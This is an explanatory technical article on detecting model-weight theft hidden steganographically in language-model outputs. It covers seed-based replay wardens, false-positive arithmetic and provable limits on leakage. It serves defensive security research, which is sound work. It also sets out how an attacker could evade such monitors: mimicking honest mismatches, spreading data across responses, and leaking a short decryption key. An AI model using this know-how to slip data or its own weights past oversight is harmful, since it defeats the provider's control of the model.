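# False-positive rates in detecting model-weight exfiltration through language-model outputs

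## How a warden checks model outputs, and what counts as a false alarm

Model-weight exfiltration is the theft of a language model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. A compromised server can leak the weights by hiding pieces of them in model answers that look ordinary. A warden is a monitor that inspects outgoing text for hidden data. Its false-positive rate is the share of outputs without hidden data that it flags, and a provider that cannot keep this rate low will soon stop acting on the alarms.

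The word "warden" comes from research on steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocuous data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from 1984 on "active wardens", devices that intercept traffic and overwrite any field a sender could fill freely. A warden for model outputs recomputes an answer and decides whether to flag it, but does not rewrite anything.

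### The threat

An inference server holds the weights and produces the answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume that an attacker fully controls such a server and can alter any message before it leaves, while an accomplice outside sends requests and reads the replies. A provider can shut or throttle most other routes for data to leave a data centre. As Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), it can watch and slow the text channel but never close it, because the server's purpose is to return text.

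Rinberg and colleagues consider a 1 TB model and a service that outputs about 1 TB a day. If all of that output could carry weights, an attacker could extract the whole model in about a day. That is the minimum time, since text that used its full capacity would be gibberish and a crude filter would stop it. Such a filter can look for odd surface patterns or for text to which a second language model assigns low probability, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past both checks with text that reads naturally.

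A warden checks model outputs to slow the leak. A transfer that finishes within hours is over before anyone can intervene, but one that takes weeks gives an incident team time to find it, and one that takes years may deliver an obsolete model. If hidden data can fill at most 0.5% of the channel without being flagged, a theft that would take one day using the whole channel takes 200 days, unless the attacker risks detection by going faster.

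### How a seed fixes each token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the odds favour the leading candidates. With logits ℓ, token *i* has probability

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T).

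As *T* approaches zero the token with the highest logit always wins, and a larger *T* flattens the odds.

The sampler then draws one token at random. On a computer, "random" here means a stream of numbers that a sampling seed determines in advance, so the same seed gives the same stream again. Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, make the draw by the Gumbel-max method. In the form that Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use, the seed yields a fresh offset g_i for each token at each position, and the sampler serves the token with the highest score

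s_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i.

The offsets follow the Gumbel distribution and are computed as g = −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution ensures that, across random seeds, each token i is selected with probability p_i.

The following invented example uses three candidate tokens, a temperature of 1 and, for brevity, the same logits at two positions in a response.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Offset, position 1 | Score, position 1 | Offset, position 2 | Score, position 2 |
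|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.000 | 56.4% | −0.300 | 1.700 | 0.611 | 2.611 |
| lake | 1.500 | 34.2% | 0.900 | 2.400 | 1.110 | 2.610 |
| sea | 0.200 | 9.3% | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 0.000 |

At position 1 the seed prescribes "lake", although "river" is the likelier word. A reader who has only the text would find any of the three words unremarkable, but a reader who also has the seed can tell that "river" would be wrong. Knowing the seed helps the defender because it leaves a server almost no choice among the many plausible outputs. The seeded margin is the gap between the two best scores. It is 0.700 at position 1 but only 0.001 at position 2, which is a near-tie.

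### Replay, and how an honest token fails it

For each response, the provider logs the prompt, the answer, the seed and the settings. A separate trusted server, the verifier, later recomputes the response from that record. If the verifier generates the answer again and compares the two texts, the comparison is reliable only up to the first difference, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning. *MarginGate* (2026), which measures how often a change of batch size alters a token, counts only positions before the first divergence, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts.

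Rinberg and colleagues avoid the problem by feeding the model the prompt and the served answer together. Because the answer already exists, a single forward pass (one run through the network) computes the logits at every position at once. The verifier adds the offsets derived from the seed to these logits to find the prescribed token at each position, given the served text before it. A position where the served token differs from the prescribed one is a token mismatch. A single benign difference therefore produces only one mismatch, and the rest of the response can still be compared. The pass typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation.

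Position 2 in the table shows how a small numerical error can cause a mismatch even when the output contains no hidden data. Suppose the production server computes a logit of 1.998 for "river", while the verifier computes 2.000. The production score for "river" is then 2.609, so the server returns "lake", which scores 2.610. The verifier's score for "river" is 2.611, which makes "river" the expected word. The same error at position 1 would not have changed the word the server returned.

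Such differences arise because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 when worked from left to right, but 0.1 when the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the differences to server load rather than parallel hardware. The same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip with the same data, gives identical results to the last bit. However, a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds. An honest answer therefore depends very slightly on other users' traffic, which the verifier does not reproduce. Different chips and software add further noise.

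The verifier must also copy the sampling procedure exactly. Ollama, another serving program, can skip the random draw when only one candidate token survives its filters. A verifier that draws anyway will then use different random numbers from the server for later tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which widens the range of honest outputs and gives an attacker more room to hide data in them.

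When replay uses the same procedure as the original generation, it reproduces most tokens but not all. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A warden that flagged every mismatch would therefore constantly flag honest traffic.

### False positives, missed detections and their units

The warden converts what it finds into a score, for example an estimate of how probable the served token was under honest inference with that seed, and flags whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A flag on honest output is a false positive. Output that carries hidden data and draws no flag is a missed detection. In symbols,

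false-positive rate = Pr(flag | honest output),

detection rate = Pr(flag | output with hidden data),

and the share of missed detections is one minus the detection rate.

A provider can estimate the false-positive rate without any examples of attacks. It collects outputs that it trusts to contain no hidden data, called a calibration set, and sets the threshold so that the desired share of them would be flagged. Rinberg and colleagues generated responses to 500 prompts, about 250,000 tokens, and scored each token. Flagging the lowest-scoring 1% gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, or some 2,500 tokens in that set. A more lenient threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more hidden data through. The detection rate can't be measured in the same way because it depends on the attack, so Rinberg and colleagues prefer to calculate the most data that any attacker could pass without being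 flagged.

All of this depends on the calibration set being honest and representative. Karvonen and colleagues assume that it comes from trusted hardware. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues require a period when the provider knows the server is clean, and when the prompt distribution, model, hardware and software are the same as in later use. If an attacker is already leaking data during that period, the leak becomes part of the baseline.

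A false-positive rate also means little until one knows what it counts. There are at least three candidates:

- **Token:** the share of honest tokens that the warden flags.
- **Response:** the share of honest responses that it flags, under whatever rule combines their tokens.
- **Monitor over its lifetime:** the probability that a warden watching only honest traffic ever raises an alarm, however long it runs.

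False-alarm rates per token, per response and over a system's lifetime can differ enormously for the same system. For one small model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches at 0.40% of honest tokens and in 41.2% of honest responses. Any fixed rule with some chance of flagging each honest response will almost surely raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. They therefore design for the lifetime measure, limiting the chance of any false alarm over the system's lifetime to 1%. Rinberg and colleagues' formal definition applies to a whole response and must hold for every seed, but their experiments report rates per token, so a number from one can't be used for the other.

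What counts as a false alarm also depends on which outputs count as "honest". A replay test flags outputs that depart from the stated model, code and settings, and theft is only one possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues built their test largely to catch faults such as a wrong temperature or weights stored at reduced precision. By the test's standard, a flag caused by a software bug is a correct detection, but a security team looking for a thief may well log it as a false alarm. The boundary is also partly a matter of choice. For one of the models Karvonen and colleagues tested, a second serving program running the same weights at the same settings diverged from the reference about as much as a deliberate cut in the precision of the model's stored working memory did. They left that program out of their main honest baseline. If they had included it, its outputs would have counted as honest,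 and the test would have had to tolerate larger divergences.

### What the method takes for granted

The verifier must be uncompromised, which is hard to ensure if an attacker has already taken over a very similar machine. The verifier can be slow, which makes it easier to secure. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it in isolation, on simpler code, or from a copy of the software that predates the break-in. Its outgoing traffic also needs a tight limit because it holds the weights too, but it has little to send beyond its decisions.

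The logs must be complete and accurate. The warden's check misses a response that was never logged, or one whose log entry shows the answer an honest server would have given instead of what was sent. To verify international agreements on AI, Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable out of the data centre and storing a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, so that the operator cannot later produce a different version.

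The attacker must not be able to predict which responses the verifier will replay, or it will hide data in the others. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on audits of commercial AI services, recommends that the server commit to all its records before the auditor picks any. If the auditor starts picking earlier, the server may learn something about how the auditor chooses. When the choices are unpredictable, the sample can be small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks will expose misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, whatever the total volume. This assumes that the check recognises every false record it draws. It may not do so when hidden data resembles numerical noise, so replaying one such response may be inconclusive.

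Rinberg and colleagues contradict themselves on the last assumption, which concerns the seeds. They let outside users set the seed in their main threat model, as a worst case, but rule this out in their appendix on trust assumptions, because an attacker who can choose seeds, or retry until a convenient one turns up, can send data in responses that replay perfectly. The method needs the appendix's stricter assumption, so a provider that lets customers choose seeds would have to stop doing so.

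An attacker who knows the seed has less power than one who can choose it. A seed-blind attacker cannot tell which token the seed prescribes, so it often makes changes that honest noise is unlikely to explain. A seed-aware attacker can stay close to the pattern of honest mismatches, but it sends less data by doing so. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues test both because someone who controls the whole server may learn the seeds.

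Even when every assumption holds, replay checks only the content of responses. It does not detect side channels, such as a message carried in the timing of replies, and it does not prevent someone from stealing a backup or a developer from copying the weights to outside storage with valid credentials. It also does not stop distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the old one's answers, because those answers are the model's normal outputs. In a footnote, Rinberg and colleagues also exclude a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A verifier running the same model with the same prompt and seed would generate the same text and find no mismatch.

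## The arithmetic of rare events: how many false alarms a given rate produces

The share of alarms that are real depends on both the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that carries hidden data. When nearly all traffic carries no hidden data, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how much traffic to check for a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages. Such a service produces 500 million responses a day, each about 500 tokens long. If one response in a million carries hidden data, and the warden flags 99% of those responses and 1% of honest ones, it flags 495 of the 500 responses with hidden data and about 5 million honest ones. An analyst who opens a flagged response at random has about one chance in 10,000 of finding hidden data.

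### The share of alarms that are real

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, all per response. A response picked at random carries hidden data and draws a flag with probability *b·d*. It is honest and draws a flag with probability (1 − *b*)·*f*. Therefore

share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

The same rule is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, the odds that a response carries hidden data are about 1 to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by *d/f*, which is 99 here. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds to about 1 to 10,000.

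For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate *f* must equal *b·d*/(1 − *b*), or 0.99 in a million, which is roughly the base rate *b*. For nine in ten to be real, *f* must be one-ninth as large, or 0.11 in a million.

| False-positive rate per response | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 495 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 495 | 0.1% |
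| 0.01% | 50,000 | 495 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 495 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50 | 495 | 91% |

The detection rate matters much less than the false-positive rate. A perfect detector would add five true alarms a day to the 495, and one that missed half of the hidden data would still raise 250. Both changes are small compared with the 5 million false alarms. On a day with no hidden data, the warden with the 1% rate raises the same 5 million false alarms.

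The base rate of one in a million is an assumption. A provider can't measure the real rate directly, because it would first have to find the hidden data.

### From tokens to responses

A replay check scores tokens, but an investigation usually starts from a response. The simplest rule flags a response if any of its tokens draws a flag. If errors at different tokens are independent, a response of *L* tokens then has a false-positive rate of

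f_response = 1 − (1 − f_token)^L.

If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens and its errors are independent, an honest 500-token response has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one flagged token. At about 500 million honest responses a day, that means about 24 million are flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens, the chance per response rises to 99.3%.

Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-positive rates for their main result, which is that hidden data can fill at most 0.5% of the channel without being flagged. They report a rate below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² % (0.01%) in their list of contributions. Both are rates per token, so under the any-token rule a 1% rate would mean flagging almost every long response, and a 0.01% rate about one in 20.

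A false-positive rate of one in a million responses requires a per-token rate of about one in 500 million. The 250,000-token calibration set described earlier is far too small to confirm that rate.

The warden could use a stricter rule and flag a response only when at least three of its tokens draw flags. If the errors really are independent, this would cut false alarms at 0.01% per token from 24 million a day to about 10,000.

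Mismatches within a response are probably not independent, however. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 responses to a single prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed, and mapped where the texts diverged. About 95% of the points they mapped had only one continuation and most of the rest had two, so the differences were concentrated at particular points. A response with many near-ties is therefore more likely to have several mismatches, while many others have none.

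Clustering does not change the number of flagged tokens, which at 0.01% per token is 25 million of the service's 250 billion daily tokens. If those flags come in clumps of ten, each within a single response, they affect only about 2.5 million responses, or 0.5% of the total. Under the any-token rule, clustering can only lower the false-positive rate per response, which cannot exceed 5% under any pattern and could in principle be as low as 0.01%.

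Under the three-token rule, each of the same clumps is large enough to trigger an alarm, so the warden flags 2.5 million honest responses a day instead of 10,000. A provider therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole honest responses, because calculating it from the token rate could be wrong by a factor of 250.

Errors can also cluster across responses when they share a harmless cause. *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images* (Le, Graf and Franz, 2013) describes this problem for detectors of data hidden in pictures. Watermarked images made up only a few per cent of online images, but they would greatly outnumber any with secret messages. A detector that mistakes many watermarks for messages can become useless. For a warden, the shared cause might be a software update or an unusual server load. A long-run average of 500 false alarms a day could then mean none for 99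 days and 50,000 on the hundredth.

### What auditing a sample changes

If the provider replays only a random sample of responses, the workload shrinks but the share of alarms that are false stays the same, because sampling removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. In the running example, auditing 1% of traffic cuts the workload by a factor of 100. The audit covers 5 million responses, of which about five carry hidden data. At the 1% false-positive rate, it produces about five true alarms and 50,000 false ones.

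To choose a sample size, Rinberg and colleagues ask how many responses an auditor must draw to include at least *k* with hidden data. If *X* is the number of such responses among *n* draws, they look for the smallest *n* that satisfies

Pr(X ≥ k) ≥ c, where X ~ Binomial(n, b)

and *c* is the desired confidence. With hidden data in 1% of messages and 99% confidence, they need about 460 audits to draw one such message and 12,460 to draw 100. These samples are tiny next to 500 million responses. At a base rate of one in a million, though, drawing even one would take about 4.6 million audits.

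The calculation gives the chance that the sample contains hidden data, but it doesn't account for false positives. If the warden flags 1% of honest responses and detects 99% of those with hidden data, the audit of 12,460 responses yields about 123 false flags and about 123 true ones. Each flag is then as likely to be wrong as right, even though the base rate here is 10,000 times higher than in the running example.

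In the audit of 460, the chance of at least one flag is 99% even if all the traffic is honest, so a single flag is almost no evidence of theft. The larger audit is more useful if the auditor looks at the total number of flags. Honest traffic would produce about 125 flags, with a standard deviation of 11, while traffic with hidden data in 1% of responses would produce about 247. If the total were near 247, the auditor could be confident that something was wrong but would not know which of the flagged responses contained hidden data.

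Rinberg and colleagues also see random audits as a deterrent. Where accounts are tied to verified identities, the fear of being caught may deter attackers even if the provider checks few responses. But audits deter only if the provider acts on its flags. If it suspended an account for every flag in the running example, it would act on about 10,000 honest responses for each one with hidden data.

### Computer intrusions and hidden data in images

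*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) used Bayes' rule to analyze this problem in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. In the paper's medical example, a patient tests positive on a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The patient has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

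Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real even if the system detected every intrusion. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

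He concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks. Several detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times his target, although a few came close to it. He also assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He supported this with research on industrial control rooms because he knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection.

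The same formula applies to a warden, but Axelsson's numbers do not. He acknowledged that he chose his base rate by judgement, and the detectors he reviewed had to learn or specify what normal activity looked like on a busy computer. A replay check starts with the seed and uses a much narrower definition of normal. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returns to the argument and urges researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives. For a warden, that would include looking for shared causes that make false alarms cluster.

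Detecting hidden data in images is a closer comparison, since the detector is again looking for hidden data. In *Towards dependable steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker (2015) objected to the usual practice of scoring detectors as if images with and without hidden data were equally common. They wanted at most one false positive per million images. Their alternative measure, FP-50, is a detector's false-positive rate when it catches half of the images with hidden data.

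In tests on more than 4 million Flickr photographs without hidden data and about 400,000 with it, one detector with conventional thresholds missed only 0.13% of the images with hidden data but flagged 0.9% of those without. The version with the fewest false alarms missed 51% and flagged 1 in 18,000. In the running example, the conventional detector would raise about 4.5 million false alarms a day and find nearly all of the 500 responses with hidden data. The stricter version would raise about 28,000 false alarms and find only 244 of the 500. The share of alarms that are real would rise roughly 80-fold, from about 0.01% to 0.9%.

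That is a good trade for anyone who has to investigate the alarms, but the result is still far from one in a million. It also came from an easy case. Pevný and Ker called the hiding method "lousy" because it packed so much data into each image. Later researchers also focused on false positives. In *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, Levecque, Klein and colleagues first fix the false-positive rate, at a very small value if necessary, and then seek the highest possible detection rate.

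The image experiments also show that establishing a low rate takes a lot of honest data. In one comparison of simple classifiers, Pevný and Ker report false-positive rates of about 1 in 9,000 or lower on the training images. On fresh images, the rates were about 1 in 5,000 or higher, and the worst was about 1 in 1,000. A provider that wants 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million needs about 3 million independent honest responses without a single false flag. Having no false flags in 500 responses, the number of prompts in the calibration set described earlier, would establish only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

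### Why a bulk theft changes the calculation

This arithmetic treats each response as a separate case, which may be the wrong way to detect the theft of a whole model. Ker (2007), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, argued that a warden in practice will intercept many messages from the same sender. He also thought that a single image holds too little evidence for false-positive rates near 1 in 100,000, unless the hiding method is badly flawed. On this view, the warden should combine scores from many messages into one decision.

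The running example supports him. Five hundred responses a day hold at most 1 MB, so stealing a 1 TB model at that pace would take at least a million days. The base rate that makes almost all the alarms false therefore assumes a theft too slow to be practical. To finish in 200 days, the attacker would have to move 5 GB a day, which would fill 2.5 million responses even if every byte carried stolen data. That raises the base rate to at least 0.5%. At a base rate of 0.5%, with the original 99% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, about a third of all alarms would be real.

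The daily total of alarms would reveal the theft much sooner than any single alarm. On a day without theft, the warden raises 5 million false alarms, and if errors are independent, the standard deviation of that total is only about 2,200. The 495 true alarms in the original example are too few to stand out from this variation, but the 200-day theft would raise the total to about 7.5 million. Under the same assumptions, an excess of just 11,000 alarms would be five standard deviations above normal. A thief who stayed below that level would need about 120 years to send 1 TB.

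That figure is unreliable because it assumes the honest rate stays fixed. If a change in server load raised that rate from 1.00% to 1.01%, the warden would see 50,000 extra flags without any theft. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't remove such a shift. Pooling by user has a similar weakness, because honest users also differ from one another. Pevný and Ker's *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, on finding guilty senders among many innocent ones, identified differences between people's cameras and image processing as a source of difficulty.

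The attacker can also spread the data across all 500 million responses, so that the 200-day theft needs only 10 bytes in each. The 99% detection rate would probably not hold for such small changes, especially if the attacker knows the seeds and imitates honest mismatches. If the warden flags 1.1% of these responses, compared with 1% of honest ones, the number of flags rises from 5 million to 5.5 million. That is far more than chance can explain, but a software update that raised the honest rate to 1.1% would produce the same increase.

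Pooling many responses into one test means detecting a theft in progress rather than hidden data in a single response, but thefts are also rare, so most alarms can still be false. Suppose a provider runs one test a day on all its traffic, with a 1% false-positive rate, and a theft is under way on one day in 10,000. About 100 alarms will be false for each real one. But the test will produce fewer than four false alarms a year, so a security team can investigate each of them properly. If the provider instead tests 10,000 servers separately every day at the same rate, it will get about 100 false alarms a day.

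*The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* proposes first identifying suspicious channels with a low false-positive rate, then searching within them using a method that misses little. More false alarms are acceptable in the second step because the base rate inside a suspicious channel is much higher.

The objection therefore holds for theft of the weights themselves, because a warden can notice a bulk transfer without a one-in-a-million false-positive rate per response, provided that its honest baseline is stable. It fails when the provider wants to act against individual users based on single responses, or when the secret is small. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so if the attacker could send it through the model's responses, one response would be enough, and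 the warden would have no others to pool.

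## What can be proved about leakage at a given false-positive rate

A better test can catch more hidden data at the same false-positive rate, up to a limit that depends on how much the attacker's traffic differs statistically from honest traffic.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) traces the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem using two prison inmates, Alice and Bob. They want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every message between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he notices a code. They need coded messages that he can't distinguish from ordinary ones. In a theft of model weights, the compromised server corresponds to Alice and the accomplice outside corresponds to Bob.

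### Cachin's limit on both error rates

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Honest messages follow a probability distribution P_C, and messages with hidden data follow another, P_S. The relative entropy between them is

D = Σ_x P_C(x) · log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

The relative entropy between the distributions of honest messages and the attacker's messages is the average evidence, in bits, that an honest message provides against the attacker having written it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

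No processing of a message can increase the relative entropy, and a warden's decision is a kind of processing, because it reduces the message to "flag" or "no flag". If α is the false-positive rate and *d* the detection rate, both per message, it follows that

α · log₂(α/d) + (1 − α) · log₂((1 − α)/(1 − d)) ≤ D.

Suppose hidden data changes responses so slightly that *D* is 0.01 bits per response. A warden that never flags an honest response can then catch at most 0.7% of responses with hidden data. This limit rises to 2.7% if the warden flags 1% of honest responses, and to 56% if it flags half of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, a flag therefore multiplies the odds of hidden data by at most 2.7, compared with 99 at the same rate in the previous section's running example.

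Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if *D* is zero, in which case the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. The attacker can still send data through such a scheme. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives the maximum amount per message, which equals the entropy of the honest source, or the average unpredictability of its messages. The sender encodes data in choices that honest traffic leaves to chance, so a source with no randomness cannot carry hidden data.

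### A hidden-message scheme for every warden

Cachin's construction assumes that all orderings of the honest messages are equally likely, which is not true of conversation. In the first full version of their paper, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) allowed each message to depend on all earlier messages. They also considered only wardens that can finish their calculations in a feasible time.

Hopper and colleagues measure the warden's success by its advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. The warden knows the honest distribution and the hiding method, and may even choose the hidden message, but it doesn't know the secret key that Alice and Bob share. Hopper and colleagues proved that hiding is secure against every such warden under two conditions, both of which are also necessary. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, must exist,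 and the sender must be able to sample honest messages. Most of modern cryptography already assumes the first condition, and an inference server meets the second because it produces its ordinary outputs by sampling from the model.

Rinberg and colleagues restate the result for a warden with a known false-positive rate. If a δ-secure pseudorandom function exists, then for any efficiently computable warden that flags a share α of honest responses, there is a hidden-message scheme that the warden catches with probability at most α + δ. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce output that looks random, and δ limits how well efficient observers can tell it from truly random output. The scheme can carry almost as many bits as the min-entropy of the honest distribution, which is log₂(1/p_max), where p_max is the probability of the most likely honest response.

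With δ close to zero, a flag on this scheme's output is almost no evidence of leakage. Flagging more outputs doesn't help, because false alarms rise about as fast as true detections. However, the theorem proves only that such a scheme exists, and Rinberg and colleagues describe it as inefficient, so it may be impractical to run. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a warden will catch every possible attacker, but it doesn't establish how well a warden can do against attackers limited to schemes they can build.

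### Why a fixed seed helps the warden

In the theorem, the amount of data that can be hidden depends on the honest distribution, so the warden can reduce it by narrowing what counts as honest, for example by fixing the seed. Without a fixed seed, the earlier choice between "river", "lake" and "sea" has a min-entropy of 0.83 bits, because the most likely token has a probability of 56.4%. A response with 500 such choices could hide about 413 bits.

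Suppose that, with the seed, numerical noise acts like a fair coin toss between two tokens at ten of the 500 positions, and the other 490 are fixed. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 honest responses, all equally likely, so the attacker can hide at most 10 bits per response without leaving the honest distribution. In the running example, with 500 million responses a day, the seed would cut undetectable leakage from about 26 GB a day to 625 MB. The minimum time to steal a 1 TB model would rise from 39 days to 1,600.

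The theorem still applies to those 10 bits. If the attacker uses the 1,024 variants equally often, its traffic is statistically identical to honest traffic, and no threshold or amount of data will expose it. Only reducing the noise would shrink this remaining leakage.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define a game to prove results about a particular warden. The compromised server holds a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights. In each of *M* rounds, the accomplice submits a prompt and a seed, and the server returns either an honest response or an altered one. The attacker wins if the accomplice can reproduce the whole string at the end and the warden has caught none of the altered responses.

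An earlier version of their paper also gave the warden two budgets, *B_I* inspections and *B_A* alarms, and the warden lost if it exceeded either. False alarms therefore used up a limited resource. For a warden whose unflagged responses can carry *C* bits in total, that version derived

Pr(attacker wins) ≤ (M − B_I)/M + 2^(C−n) + exp(−B_I · D(B_A/B_I ‖ α)),

where the last relative entropy compares two rates and uses natural logarithms. The terms cover three ways to lose: the warden doesn't inspect the response that matters, the accomplice guesses the bits that did not get through, or false alarms exhaust the budget.

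The last term requires the false-positive rate α to be below *B_A*/*B_I*, so a provider can derive a target rate from the size of its security team. If it inspects 5 million responses a day and can investigate 500 alarms, the rate per response must be below 1 in 10,000. At half that rate, the chance that false alarms use up all 500 investigations in a day is about e⁻⁹⁷. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but the previous section gave reasons to expect clusters.

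The first term is much less useful. It equals 0.99 when 1% of responses are inspected, so the bound rules out very little. In the abstract game, an attacker can put the entire string into one response and hope that nobody inspects it, but Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is not feasible for real weights.

The later version of the paper uses a simpler definition that covers a single response. A warden is (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if two limits hold for every seed:

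- It flags an honest response with probability at most α.
- An attacker can get an *n*-bit secret past it, beyond what blind guessing would achieve, with probability at most ε.

### Theorem 5.1 and why it gives no usable trade-off

Theorem 5.1 applies even if the server and the accomplice both know the seed. The warden computes the fixed-seed sampling likelihood of a whole response of ℓ tokens, which is the estimated probability that honest inference with that seed would have produced it. It flags the response if it is too improbable, that is, if its surprisal, log₂(1/probability), exceeds τ bits per token. With a vocabulary of |T| tokens, Rinberg and colleagues prove that this warden is (α, ε)-exfiltration secure for

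α = |T|^ℓ · 2^(−ℓτ) and ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

Both bounds follow from counting responses. Each flagged response has a probability below 2^(−ℓτ), and there are at most |T|^ℓ possible responses, so the probability of flagging an honest response is at most |T|^ℓ · 2^(−ℓτ). Each response that passes has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can pass, and an attacker choosing among them can send at most ℓτ bits.

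The trouble appears when one puts in numbers. Take a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷, and a response of 500 tokens.

| Threshold τ, bits per token | Bound on false-positive rate per response | Bound on hidden data per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2⁸⁴⁹⁰ | 10 bits |
| 1 | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 500 bits |
| 17 | 1 | 8,500 bits |
| 17.1 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 8,550 bits |

The first three rows give no guarantee against false alarms, because their bounds on α are at least 1 and a probability can't exceed 1. The bound on α drops below 1 only when τ is greater than 17, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. But 500 tokens from this vocabulary can't carry more than 8,500 bits, so the leakage bound in the last row is uninformative. For any vocabulary and response length, no threshold gives a meaningful limit on both the false-positive rate and leakage.

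The theorem is correct but very loose, because the proof treats every possible string of tokens as something an honest server might produce. In the example with ten coin tosses, each honest response has a surprisal of exactly 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. A warden with a threshold of 0.02 would raise no false alarms and let at most 10 bits leak, while the formula for α gives 2⁸⁴⁹⁰.

Rinberg and colleagues expect far fewer responses to pass than in the worst case for many prompts and seeds, and they also state the bound on ε in terms of the number that pass. That number depends on the model, the hardware and the prompt, so a provider has to measure the trade-off between false alarms and leakage. The paper's headline limit of 0.5% of the channel comes from such measurements, not from Theorem 5.1.

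### Tighter bounds when the attacker can't see the seed in advance

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 describe the warden differently. At each position, the warden permits a set of tokens, usually only the one that the seed prescribes. It permits more than one token with probability *p*, and *q* is the number of tokens it permits in that case. If it permits more than one only when two candidates are nearly tied, *q* is 2.

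Theorem 5.3 limits an attacker who never draws a flag to

(p + ε) · log₂ q bits per token,

where ε is now an arbitrarily small constant. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, this is just over 0.02 bits per token. The reasoning is simple: 2% of positions offer a choice, and a choice between two tokens carries one bit.

The assumptions prevent the attacker from finding text with an unusual number of near-ties. Each token changes what follows, so a server that could try many continuations might steer the response towards positions where it has a choice. The theorem therefore requires a cryptographic hash function to generate the random numbers as the response proceeds, using a key the attacker does not have. It also limits how many times the attacker can query that function, in proportion to the length of the response. Rinberg and colleagues suggest enforcing this limit through a minimum output speed,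 which leaves no time to search. Meeting these requirements would mean changing how models are served, because a server that derives the random numbers from a seed it holds can look ahead without limit.

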